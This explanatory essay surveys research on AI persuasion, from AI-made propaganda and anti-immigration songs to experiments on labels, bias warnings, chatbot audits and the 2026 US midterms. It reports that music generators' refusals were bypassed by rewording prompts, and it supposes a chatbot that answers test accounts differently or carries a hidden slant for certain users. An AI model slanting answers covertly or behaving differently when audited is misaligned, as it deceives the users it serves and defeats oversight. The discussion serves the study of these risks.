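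Many people have AI music in their collections without realising it. Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track. The two figures describe different people, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

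A very small share of AI tracks is enough to produce the 57%, so the figure doesn't imply heavy exposure. If one track in 500 is AI-generated and someone has saved 500 tracks at random, the chance that at least one is AI-generated is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. One forgotten track in a playlist of that size is unlikely to influence anyone.

Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has used an "AI Persona" badge to mark artist profiles whose public identity doesn't represent a real person. Spotify leaves these artists out of its recommendations by default, though people who follow them may still get their music. Artists can apply the badge themselves. Spotify's reviewers add a "Likely AI Persona" badge to other profiles, starting with those with large audiences, according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*.

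The badge describes only the artist's identity, so a real person who uploads AI-generated songs under their own name and photograph doesn't need one. Spotify leaves it to artists to disclose in a song's credits that they used AI. Apple Music is introducing labels for music in which AI played a material role, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. The music shop Bandcamp has banned AI music, according to Pulse Z.

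### Can only 3% of listeners tell?

News sites often repeat that only 3% of people can tell AI music from human music, as BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* did in 2026. The figure comes from Deezer's 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Participants heard two fully AI-generated tracks and one that was not, and had to decide which, if any, were fully AI-generated.

O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants failed unless they got all three tracks right. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would have a ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% chance of passing. With 97% failing, the participants did much worse than that. Being unable to hear the difference cannot explain this result, so something must have pushed them towards wrong answers.

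The choice of tracks is one possible reason. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, who were right 43% of the time, and one person got all three right. Several guessed that one of the AI songs was real because they thought it was so bad that it had to be a trap. Participants may also have expected fewer than two of the three to be AI-generated. The survey is fair evidence that people were bad at judging these three tracks, but it doesn't show that 3% of people have an ability the rest lack.

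In a more careful test, *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired each AI song, taken from those Suno users had shared on Reddit, with a song by an independent human artist. Some pairs were random, and others were songs in the same genre that software rated as very similar. Participants could say that one song was AI-generated, that both or neither were, or that they couldn't tell.

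The researchers analysed 1,232 answers from 308 people. When participants picked one song in a pair as AI-generated, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time if the two songs were similar. They were right 75% of the time for similar songs with lyrics. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better. Participants who explained their choices often mentioned the vocals.

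People can sometimes recognise AI music when they are trying to and have a close comparison, but neither is usual in everyday listening. The songs tested were from 2023 to early 2025, and music generators have improved since. *Melody or Machine* (2025) describes another listening test, in which people rated songs from some AI systems as more realistic than human-made ones.

A listener who mistakes an AI singer for a human may still understand that the song is about why the country should go to war.

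### The Russian war songs

On 2 October 2026, The New York Times reported that hundreds of AI-generated songs glorifying Russian soldiers and dehumanising Ukrainians were available on streaming services. Terrecon, a Ukrainian non-profit, had catalogued 981 songs of Russian war propaganda, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал (*Россия заваливает стриминги ИИ-песнями*, 2026). They range from sentimental ballads to thrash metal and have appeared on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and Deezer. Most date from after 2024, by which time Suno and Udio had made such songs easy to produce.

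Many of the songs justify the 2022 invasion or insult Ukrainians. One of the best known, a rock tribute to two Russian artillery weapons, got more than two million views on YouTube in two years. Sergei Vaseikin, who uploaded it, comes from a settlement near the Siberian city of Tyumen. Another popular song, "A Soldier's Daughter", romanticises the sacrifices of Russian troops.

Two million views in two years is about 2,700 a day, a large audience for an amateur and much larger than most of the covert campaigns OpenAI exposed could reach. But this song is one of the most successful, and the other 980 could have many views in total or very few. The view count also doesn't show who was listening. People who choose to play a tribute to Russian artillery probably support the army already, so the songs may mostly keep up supporters' morale.

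There is little evidence that the Russian state directed the songs. Israelinfo (2026) presents them as the work of Russian propagandists, while the Indian newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026), summarising the same New York Times report, says it is unclear how far Russia is behind them. A representative of Russia's Institute for Internet Development said the institute had supported more than 350 artistic projects about the war. This shows that official money exists for such art, but not that any of it paid for these songs. Some of the creators may be enthusiasts using music generators on their own initiative.

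The companies' safeguards did not stop people from making this kind of music. Andhra Jyothy reports that when researchers asked music generators for similar songs in Russian and English, some generators rejected the requests at first but produced the songs after small changes to the wording. Moderation filters tend to look for particular forbidden words, so lyrics that call for violence in other words can get through.

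Russia also has popular human singers who promote the war. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian pro-war singer releases AI music video showing exiled opposition figures* (2026) describes a video by Shaman, a pop star whose earlier patriotic songs have each been streamed millions of times. The song is his own, but he used AI to show exiled critics of the war singing it. AI adds many cheaply made pro-war songs, but none of the known ones has clearly reached more people than the human stars do.

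### Draft dodgers and asylum centres

In 2024, songs in Ukrainian that encouraged men to avoid military service spread on TikTok. One of them, "Mother, I Am a Draft Dodger", circulated in many versions and started a trend of users making their own videos. Ukrainian intelligence called the songs Russian disinformation. They were aimed at people who might still have been undecided, and the number of versions could have made draft evasion look normal. But Ukrainian men had much stronger reasons to avoid the front than a song, and nobody has measured whether the songs changed any decisions.

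Anti-immigration songs have reached charts in western Europe. In August 2024, "Verknallt in einen Talahon" entered the top 50 of the German singles chart. "Talahon" is a slang word for young men from immigrant families, and critics accused the song of spreading racist stereotypes. Its creator, who calls himself Butterbro, wrote the lyrics himself and generated the music and vocals with AI. He described the song as a joke about macho behaviour.

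In November 2025, a Dutch song against centres for asylum seekers, by JW "Broken Veteran", topped a Spotify chart of fast-spreading songs. It disappeared from the service within days. Spotify said the rights holders had removed it, while the artist said he didn't know why it had disappeared.

Both songs found an audience without needing fake accounts. But people may have played them because they already agreed with the message, found the songs funny, or had read about the controversy. Chart positions therefore don't show whether the songs changed anyone's mind.

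### How a song might persuade

A song could influence people in ways that an argument can't. Someone who is cooking or driving may take in a chorus without disputing it. Replaying the song repeats its claims, and repetition can make a claim seem more believable. The music may also arouse pride or anger, which the listener comes to associate with the song's subject. And a song sung together at a rally can become a sign of belonging, so that rejecting its message feels like leaving the group.

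These explanations are plausible, but some conflict with each other. A listener who isn't paying enough attention to argue with the lyrics may not understand them either. Songs also contain few facts, and facts were among the best predictors of attitude change in many of the chatbot experiments.

Experiments on human-made music have found that lyrics can immediately affect how listeners think, feel and behave. *Effects of songs with prosocial lyrics on prosocial thoughts, affect, and behavior* (Greitemeyer, 2009) found that people were more helpful after hearing songs such as Michael Jackson's "Heal the World" than after neutral songs. *Employing music exposure to reduce prejudice and discrimination* (Greitemeyer and Schwab, 2014) found that songs in favour of integration reduced prejudice. *Exposure to Violent Media* (Anderson, Carnagey and Eubanks, 2003) found that violent lyrics increased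 hostile feelings and aggressive thoughts.

All of these experiments measured people soon after they had listened. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, since they heard a song about healing the world and were then asked for help. A field experiment by Ruth (2017) partly avoids this problem because it observed customers in a German café, who had not come to take part in a study. They bought more fair-trade coffee when the songs playing had prosocial lyrics.

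Sometimes the style of the music seems to matter more than the words. For *Does the Music Matter?* (2012), LaMarre, Knobloch-Westerwick and Hoplamazian played music to white American students in a waiting room and later asked them to divide money among student groups. Students who heard pop divided it roughly equally between ethnic groups. Those who heard white-power rock gave more to the white group, but so did those who heard mainstream rock, which had no racist message. The researchers suggest that rock reminded the students of their own group. If so, writing new lyrics may help propagandists less than choosing the right style of music.

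Music can also influence choices without people realising it. North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1997) alternated French and German music beside a supermarket's wine shelves. French wine outsold German wine on days with French music, and the reverse happened on days with German music. Only six of 44 shoppers who answered questions thought the music had affected their choice. But the sample was small, and few people have strong convictions about which country's wine to buy.

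Some well-known findings on music have been hard to reproduce. In *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*, Gorn (1982) showed students a picture of a pen while playing music they would probably like or dislike. After the pleasant music, 79% chose a pen in the advertised colour, compared with 30% after the unpleasant music. Kellaris and Cox (1989) found no such effect in three experiments and suspected that Gorn's students had guessed the purpose of his experiment. Vermeulen and Beukeboom (2016) later reported new evidence for the effect, so the question is still open.

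Experiments on lyrics are also open to doubt, because many of them assume that hearing words about kindness or violence makes related thoughts and actions more likely for a short time, which psychologists call priming. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce several famous priming effects on behaviour, such as the finding that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. Lyrics may still influence people, but a few small studies with striking results are weak evidence of how much.

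### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether AI-generated songs change what listeners believe.

Music generators would make such an experiment easier to run. Researchers could produce two songs with nearly the same tune, voice and style, one with lyrics against a planned asylum centre and the other with lyrics about the weather. They would randomly choose one to add to each participant's usual playlist, leave it there for several weeks and then ask about asylum policy in a survey that seemed unrelated. Another group could read the political lyrics without music, which would show how much the music adds. To learn whether AI songs persuade differently from human ones, the researchers would also need a version sung by a human.

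The experiment would have to be large. If a song moved opinions by one point out of 100, about as much as a campaign advertisement, and answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would need about 3,500 in each group if they also asked for opinions beforehand and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8.

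## Whether knowing that it is AI, or biased, protects people

People can know that an AI made something without knowing that it is biased or that someone is using it to change their minds. For example, Spotify's "AI Persona" badge shows that an artist isn't a real person, but not whether a song is propaganda.

### Labels that name an AI as the author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the kind of label that lawmakers have proposed. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

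The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made almost no difference. Labelled messages were an estimated 0.1 points more persuasive than unlabelled ones, with a range from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. Of the people who saw the label, 95% believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

Among people who saw no label, 31% already thought an AI had written the message, so the label changed what about 64% of people believed about the author. If the label affected only them, it reduced the message's effect by at most 1.7 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 2.7 points each, or a little over a quarter. Believing that an AI wrote the message may therefore make it slightly less persuasive, but most of its effect would remain.

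The messages relied on evidence, which may sound credible whoever presents it. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more when an AI writes in a more human style. A moving story about a sick child, for instance, would probably be much less persuasive if readers learned that the child didn't exist.

Earlier research had suggested a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. But people are poor judges of what persuades them, so a lower rating does not show that the AI-labelled arguments changed fewer minds.

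Whether an LLM was presented as an AI or a human also made no clear difference in conversations about false beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had an LLM argue with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported one, and introduced it to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the change in belief did not depend on which of the two people thought they were talking to.

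### Arguing less with a machine

Believing that they are talking to an AI can even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more.

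They also argued less, using fewer words such as "but" and "however", disagreeing openly less often and giving fewer reasons for their own position. Having to think of reasons for an opinion can make people hold it more firmly. Participants in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. The participants here may have argued less because they saw little point in it.

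Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino and his co-author told participants that the AI could change its mind, and again when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. In the third test, participants read a message they could not answer, and labelling its source as an AI gave no advantage. That would explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no advantage, since their participants also only read a message.

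It doesn't explain the result from Boissin and colleagues, whose participants did have a conversation. One possible reason is that Boissin and colleagues compared the AI with a human expert, while Tomaino compared it with another participant. People may see as little point in arguing with an expert as with a machine. The topics also differed, and someone with no strong feelings about morning exercise may argue harder about immigration, whoever is on the other side.

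The debates between participants and GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern, in which people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. But FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* points out that people could instead have decided their opponent was an AI because it had changed their mind. Tomaino's experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided what each participant would believe.

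People may also be less wary of AI messages because they expect a machine to be neutral. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more open to opposing messages that supposedly came from an AI. They saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Labeling a message as AI-written could therefore make such readers more receptive to it.

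### Telling people that the chatbot is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how persuasive a chatbot is when people stop thinking of it as neutral. The participants were 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on some question, for example by believing that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade each person of the economists' view in a three-round conversation.

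Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- a notice that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed
- the same warning with facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi

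Participants who saw the blank screen moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning about the opposing party reduced this shift by 23%, and the version with Altman reduced it by 28% (95% range 16% to 40%). Of the participants who saw the blank screen, 34% abandoned their original view altogether, compared with 22% of those who saw the Altman version. The notice about bias in general had no detectable effect.

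People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed the chatbot. This fits Tomaino's account, though people may also argue more because they remain unconvinced. The warning worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

The warning protected people against a truthful chatbot, making them less likely to accept what most economists believe. It also slightly reduced their trust in AI and their willingness to let it challenge their opinions again. A politician whose claims a chatbot keeps correcting could use the same method, using only true facts about the company's owner.

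### Warning people about persuasion

People tend to resist a message more when they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, applied this idea by giving participants a short warning that LLMs make mistakes, can have motives other than giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

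In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the AI would take. The AI usually argued against the participant's initial view. The table shows how much each warning reduced the change in opinion on a 100-point scale.

| Experiment and warning | Reduction (points) | 95% range |
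|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Fifteen questions, general warning | 3.2 | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| Fifteen questions, general warning plus the AI's side | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |
| Both experiments combined | 2.1 | 0.7 to 3.4 |

Orchinik and Rand's main estimate is that warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% range 37% to 60%), which they calculated by averaging the percentage reductions across topics and experiments. Averaging the reductions in points instead gives 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 points without a warning. The two calculations differ because some conversations shifted opinions much more than others. The warnings clearly helped, but the narrow range understates the uncertainty about whether they removed half of the effect or a quarter.

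It is unknown how long the protection lasts, because participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions right after it. People who see the same warning every day may stop paying attention to it. Some participants may also have reported less change of opinion on the slider than they felt, to show that they had not been fooled.

With the warning, trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. This is an advantage over the warnings about political bias. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning makes people resist misleading arguments more than sound ones.

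The warning covered errors, bias and persuasion together, so it is also unclear which part worked. Telling people which side the AI took added almost nothing. This warning described a deliberate attempt to manipulate, while the notice about general bias that failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment described bias as a flaw that companies try to correct. That may be why only this warning worked, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

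Warning people that an AI would try to change their minds did not clearly protect them in conversations about conspiracy theories. In one version of the conversations in *Just the facts*, 132 people were told this beforehand. Their belief still fell by about nine points, which was not detectably less than without the warning. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either, although a debate should encourage people to argue back.

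With groups of that size, the researchers had slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting that the effect had halved, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. The subject may matter too. A believer who sees good evidence that a document was forged has a reason to change their mind whatever the AI's motives, while a one-sided case about housing is easier to doubt.

General familiarity with AI seems to protect people less than a warning would. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that an expert had recommended, before and after an AI assistant argued against it. Those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more, although they didn't trust it more. Because these were self-ratings, the result may reflect confidence as much as understanding.

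### Why warnings may fail for writing suggestions

Warnings about slanted autocomplete did not reduce its influence, and nobody has established why the results for conversations are different. Warnings may help mainly by prompting people to argue back, which they can do in a conversation by disputing a claim in their next message. A writer using autocomplete can reject a suggestion, but only after reading it.

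She would also have to stay alert through dozens of suggestions while trying to write. In a conversation, the user is mainly paying attention to the AI's argument, so a suspicious person has fewer distractions.

Both explanations are conjecture, and the difference may be smaller than it looks. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment had roughly 1,000 people in each group, probably many more than the autocomplete experiment, and the warnings were worded differently. Researchers could test the explanations by presenting the same arguments to some people as writing suggestions and to others as chatbot replies, and giving half of each group the same warning.

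### What disclosure rules can achieve

Gallegos and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as a law that requires labels on AI-generated content, and two 2023 bills in the US Congress that called for similar rules. Such labels can prevent people from mistaking an AI for a person. This matters even if the labels don't change anyone's opinion, because people may want to avoid AI content, or to know whether a sympathetic stranger in a support group is human. Platforms could also use labels to show AI content to fewer people.

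AI labels might protect people more from a false impression of consensus than from a single argument. A reader who sees forty comments in favour of a new road may take them as the views of forty residents, and would probably give them less weight if each carried an AI label. Researchers have not tested this with AI comments, and people who run covert campaigns have a strong incentive to ignore a labelling rule.

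The evidence gives little reason to expect that telling users they are talking to an AI will protect them from persuasion in conversations, and Tomaino's results suggest it could make them easier to persuade. The evidence better supports requiring companies to disclose when they have instructed a chatbot to promote something. But even if that disclosure halved the effect of a persuasive conversation, a ten-point shift would still be five points, several times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement.

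A disclosure rule also depends on the company admitting what it is doing. Users are unlikely to notice undisclosed persuasion themselves, since hidden arguments made participants only slightly more suspicious in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment. Users need protection that works even when they notice nothing. One example is instructing the model to be accurate, which weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories without any effort by the user. But the company has to choose to give that instruction.

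### Checking the answers from outside

The regular outside audits that Velez and colleagues suggested do not require the company's goodwill. An auditor would have to ask each question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. Raters would then judge which side each answer favoured, without knowing which company or date it came from. A sudden change on one subject, or a gap between one company's chatbot and its competitors', would be a reason to investigate.

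In an invented example, an auditor holds 200 conversations about basic income each month. In March, 12% of the answers favour the policy, and in April 20% do. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so an auditor who checks 100 subjects a month would get about three false alarms. With 1,000 conversations a month, the same gap would almost never appear by chance.

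Even accurate history summaries shifted readers' opinions in Shu and colleagues' experiment, so auditors have to check what an answer leaves out as well as whether its facts are right. They should also look at chatbots that neither flatter users nor know much about them, because in *Personalized to Persuade* the most persuasive assistant was the neutral one that did not tailor its explanations.

Deciding what counts as slanted is harder than spotting a change. If most economists reject a claim about rent control, a chatbot that gives both sides equal space is balanced, but it misleads people about how much economists agree. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that found a left-wing slant in chatbots' answers about American politics, some of it based on users' ratings. These ratings measure the bias people perceive, so they miss any slant that people don't notice.

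The US government has moved to make companies measure political bias in the AI systems they sell to federal agencies, according to a December 2025 Reuters report that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite. These measurements may reveal slants that a company did not intend, but a company that wanted to hide a slant would be in charge of measuring it.

It could also try to hide a slant from outsiders by giving balanced answers to accounts it recognises as tests, or by using the hidden instruction only with certain users. Auditors could get around this by asking volunteers to share their real conversations, which would include the long personal histories that new test accounts lack. But the volunteers would have to let strangers read what they had told their chatbot.

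## How much influence AI has outside experiments

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers are slanted, but not how much the slant matters. That depends on how many people ask the question, how far the answer moves them and how long the change lasts. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

average influence = share of people reached × effect on each × fraction of the effect that lasts

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the effect, since researchers pay people to have the conversation.

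Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, collected figures for all three. In their first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for reduced college fees. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, about five of which remained five weeks later. The researchers also ran an advertisement through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

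If those 73 people were as easy to persuade as the participants in the experiment, the average lasting effect on everyone who saw the advertisement was:

(73 ÷ 8,253) × 13 × (5 ÷ 13) ≈ 0.044 percentage points

That is one extra supporter for about every 2,300 people. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did.

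Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so the most important one is the one with the most room to grow.

| Change to the example | Average lasting effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.044 |
| Chatbot moves people by 20.3 points, as newer models did on this question | 0.069 |
| None of the effect fades | 0.115 |
| One in ten people who see the advertisement talks to the chatbot | 0.5 |
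| Everyone who sees it talks to the chatbot | 5 |

The result would be more than a hundred times larger if everyone talked to the chatbot, but less than three times larger if none of the effect faded. Persistence is also the least certain of the three. On the average of three five-point questions, 57% of the effect remained after five weeks, compared with 38% in the example. In the contests against expert humans, about 14% remained after five to ten months.

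Multiplying averages also assumes that the people a campaign reaches are as persuadable as everyone else. If a chatbot mostly attracts people who already agree with it, the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

### The price of a persuaded voter

The political scientist John Zaller separated persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Chen and colleagues use this distinction to compare costs. A campaign pays for every person who receives the message, so the cost of one extra vote is the cost of reaching a person divided by the lasting effect on that person.

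| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement for a chatbot, no payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid conversation on the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

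The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published the study. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the study's range for chatbots as $48 to $75.

Chatbots look cheaper than the YouTube advertisement only because Chen and colleagues assumed that just 1% of the advertisement's effect in an experiment would carry over to the real world. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked, whose median answer was 14%. They chose it because field experiments on campaigns often find almost no effect and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote, far less than any of the chatbots.

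The researchers, meanwhile, counted 100% of the chatbots' effect. Someone who types replies is paying attention, which is a reason to discount a chatbot's effect less than an advertisement's, but it hardly justifies a hundredfold difference. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect. Their figures therefore don't settle which method is cheaper.

Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. More persuasive models have appeared since then, but they still can't influence the 99% of people who scroll past the invitation to talk.

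### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

A persuader doesn't need to advertise to people who bring up politics with a chatbot themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week, several weeks before the November elections. Among American conversations in the company's consumer app, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for.

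On Election Day in 2026, about 10% of Americans' conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections or voting was about ten times what it had been earlier. In the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, election-related activity reached just over 1% of use, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The 2024 figure is not directly comparable because it covers all of Anthropic's products, including those that businesses use.

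*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026 to check whether elections cause such increases. Eight states with enough data held primaries in May, and 22 others held theirs later. The political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in the eight states and barely changed in the others. Only two of 210 topics grew more than politics in the eight states relative to the others, so the rise was probably not a coincidence.

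The same analysis found that nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Most people seem to use Claude for reference rather than advice. An explanation can still influence them, as the experiments with slanted summaries showed, but giving one is very different from arguing hard for a position for nine minutes.

The small shares may also understate how much these conversations matter. According to the analysis, political posts once made up only about 6% of what Facebook users saw, yet many people believed the site could affect elections. And the share of people who consult chatbots about politics can be larger than the share of conversations about it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with computer code a hundred times and about a ballot once has consulted it about politics, although politics makes up only about 1% of their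 conversations.

To calculate how many people are reached, researchers would need to know how many voters consult any chatbot about their vote. About half of American adults use chatbots, but pollsters rarely ask about political use, according to the same analysis. The figures for Claude may not apply to other chatbots, because its most common uses include running a business and doing homework.

Velez and colleagues found in their eight-week experiment that even a chatbot with a hidden agenda has few chances to pursue it in ordinary conversations.

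### The 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on advertisements made with AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September. Spending on such advertisements later reached at least $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

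Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts spending on all campaign advertising at more than $7 billion by late October, so the known AI advertisements made up less than 3% of it.

More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Many viewers may therefore not have known that AI had made them.

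Democrats mostly avoided AI advertisements and told voters that the Republican ones came from a party that didn't care about the truth, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026) reports that Democrats then won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans.

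James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) targeted most often, won the Senate race in Texas. After the defeat, Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Their views are useful but don't measure the advertisements' effect, because people on a losing side have reasons to blame their tools. The election result doesn't measure it either, because a candidate can win despite an advertisement that cost them votes.

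These advertisements are also a poor test of the abilities that chatbots showed in experiments. A 30-second video made with AI can't answer objections or supply 25 facts, and a person may have written the script. Ordinary campaign advertisements have very small effects, and there is little reason to expect much larger ones just because AI makes the advertisements cheaper to produce.

AI text conversations are a closer test. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters so that more people would feel listened to. Campaigns gave such chatbots approved material and instructions. The chatbots recorded voters' concerns and sometimes tried to change voters' minds. The software can hold thousands of conversations a day.

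Few people wanted to talk, however. In one campaign Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

If all 1,700 had shifted by a lasting five points, as in the college fees example, the campaign would have gained 85 votes, an effect of 0.085 percentage points on the people it targeted. This is close to the 0.13 points that Kalla and Broockman found for human contact late in a general election. The estimate is generous, because many of the replies were probably short and voters are harder to move on candidates than on college fees.

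### The argument that AI persuasion is missing

Tadepalli argues that if AI can persuade people better than experts can, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible by now. He finds none in the midterms, in the foreign influence operations that OpenAI has exposed, or in the accounts that argued for chip sales to China.

His most original evidence comes from opinion polls. He argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, there would have been a late swing towards the Republicans, who sent most of them. The polls would have missed part of that swing, so Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

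Tadepalli attributes the gap between experiments and elections to persuasion being easier in experiments. Participants have agreed to pay attention to a long conversation, while a canvasser first has to keep people from closing the door. Participants also probably don't hold very firm views on the subject, and they tend to trust the chatbot.

He also treats AI's apparent failure to persuade people outside experiments as a warning about other tests. AI has improved fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, and researchers disagree about whether it will improve as quickly at vaguer ones. Persuasion is a vague task on which people can compare test results with real events.

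Simon is more cautious. He accepts that AI can persuade people, and very cheaply, but thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including uses he would welcome, such as helping people to quit smoking.

Some researchers also doubt that persuasion can become much more effective. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that Robb Willer, a sociologist at Stanford, suspects the effects of persuasion are already closer to their maximum than to their minimum, since people have studied it for thousands of years. The same article says that Brendan Nyhan compares today's fears with those about earlier communication technologies, and that many of those earlier fears turned out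 to be exaggerated.

The college fees example supports Simon's emphasis on attention, because limited attention reduced the average effect more than a hundredfold, while fading reduced it less than threefold. Only studies that could have detected persuasion can support Tadepalli's stronger claim that it isn't there.

### Why a real effect could go unseen

Polls may reach too few supporters of one party or misjudge who will vote, among other problems, and such errors can easily be larger than any plausible effect of AI advertising. Suppose that AI advertisements won Republicans half a point after the last polls. Without the advertisements, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points instead of four, and nobody could tell from the size of the error whether the advertisements had any effect.

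The final polling error would also not include any earlier persuasion, because polls would already have picked it up. Campaigns had spent at least $80 million on AI advertisements by early September, and anyone those ads had persuaded would have told pollsters their new preference.

The election result is also a poor test of AI's influence. National Journal's *The problem with analyzing a tsunami election* (2026) observes that the landslide was a rejection of Trump and the Republicans but doesn't necessarily show what else voters wanted. A strong national swing can hide a small effect in the opposite direction. Tadepalli's evidence does make a very large effect unlikely, since a technology that moved voters by ten points should have saved at least some of the candidates who relied on it.

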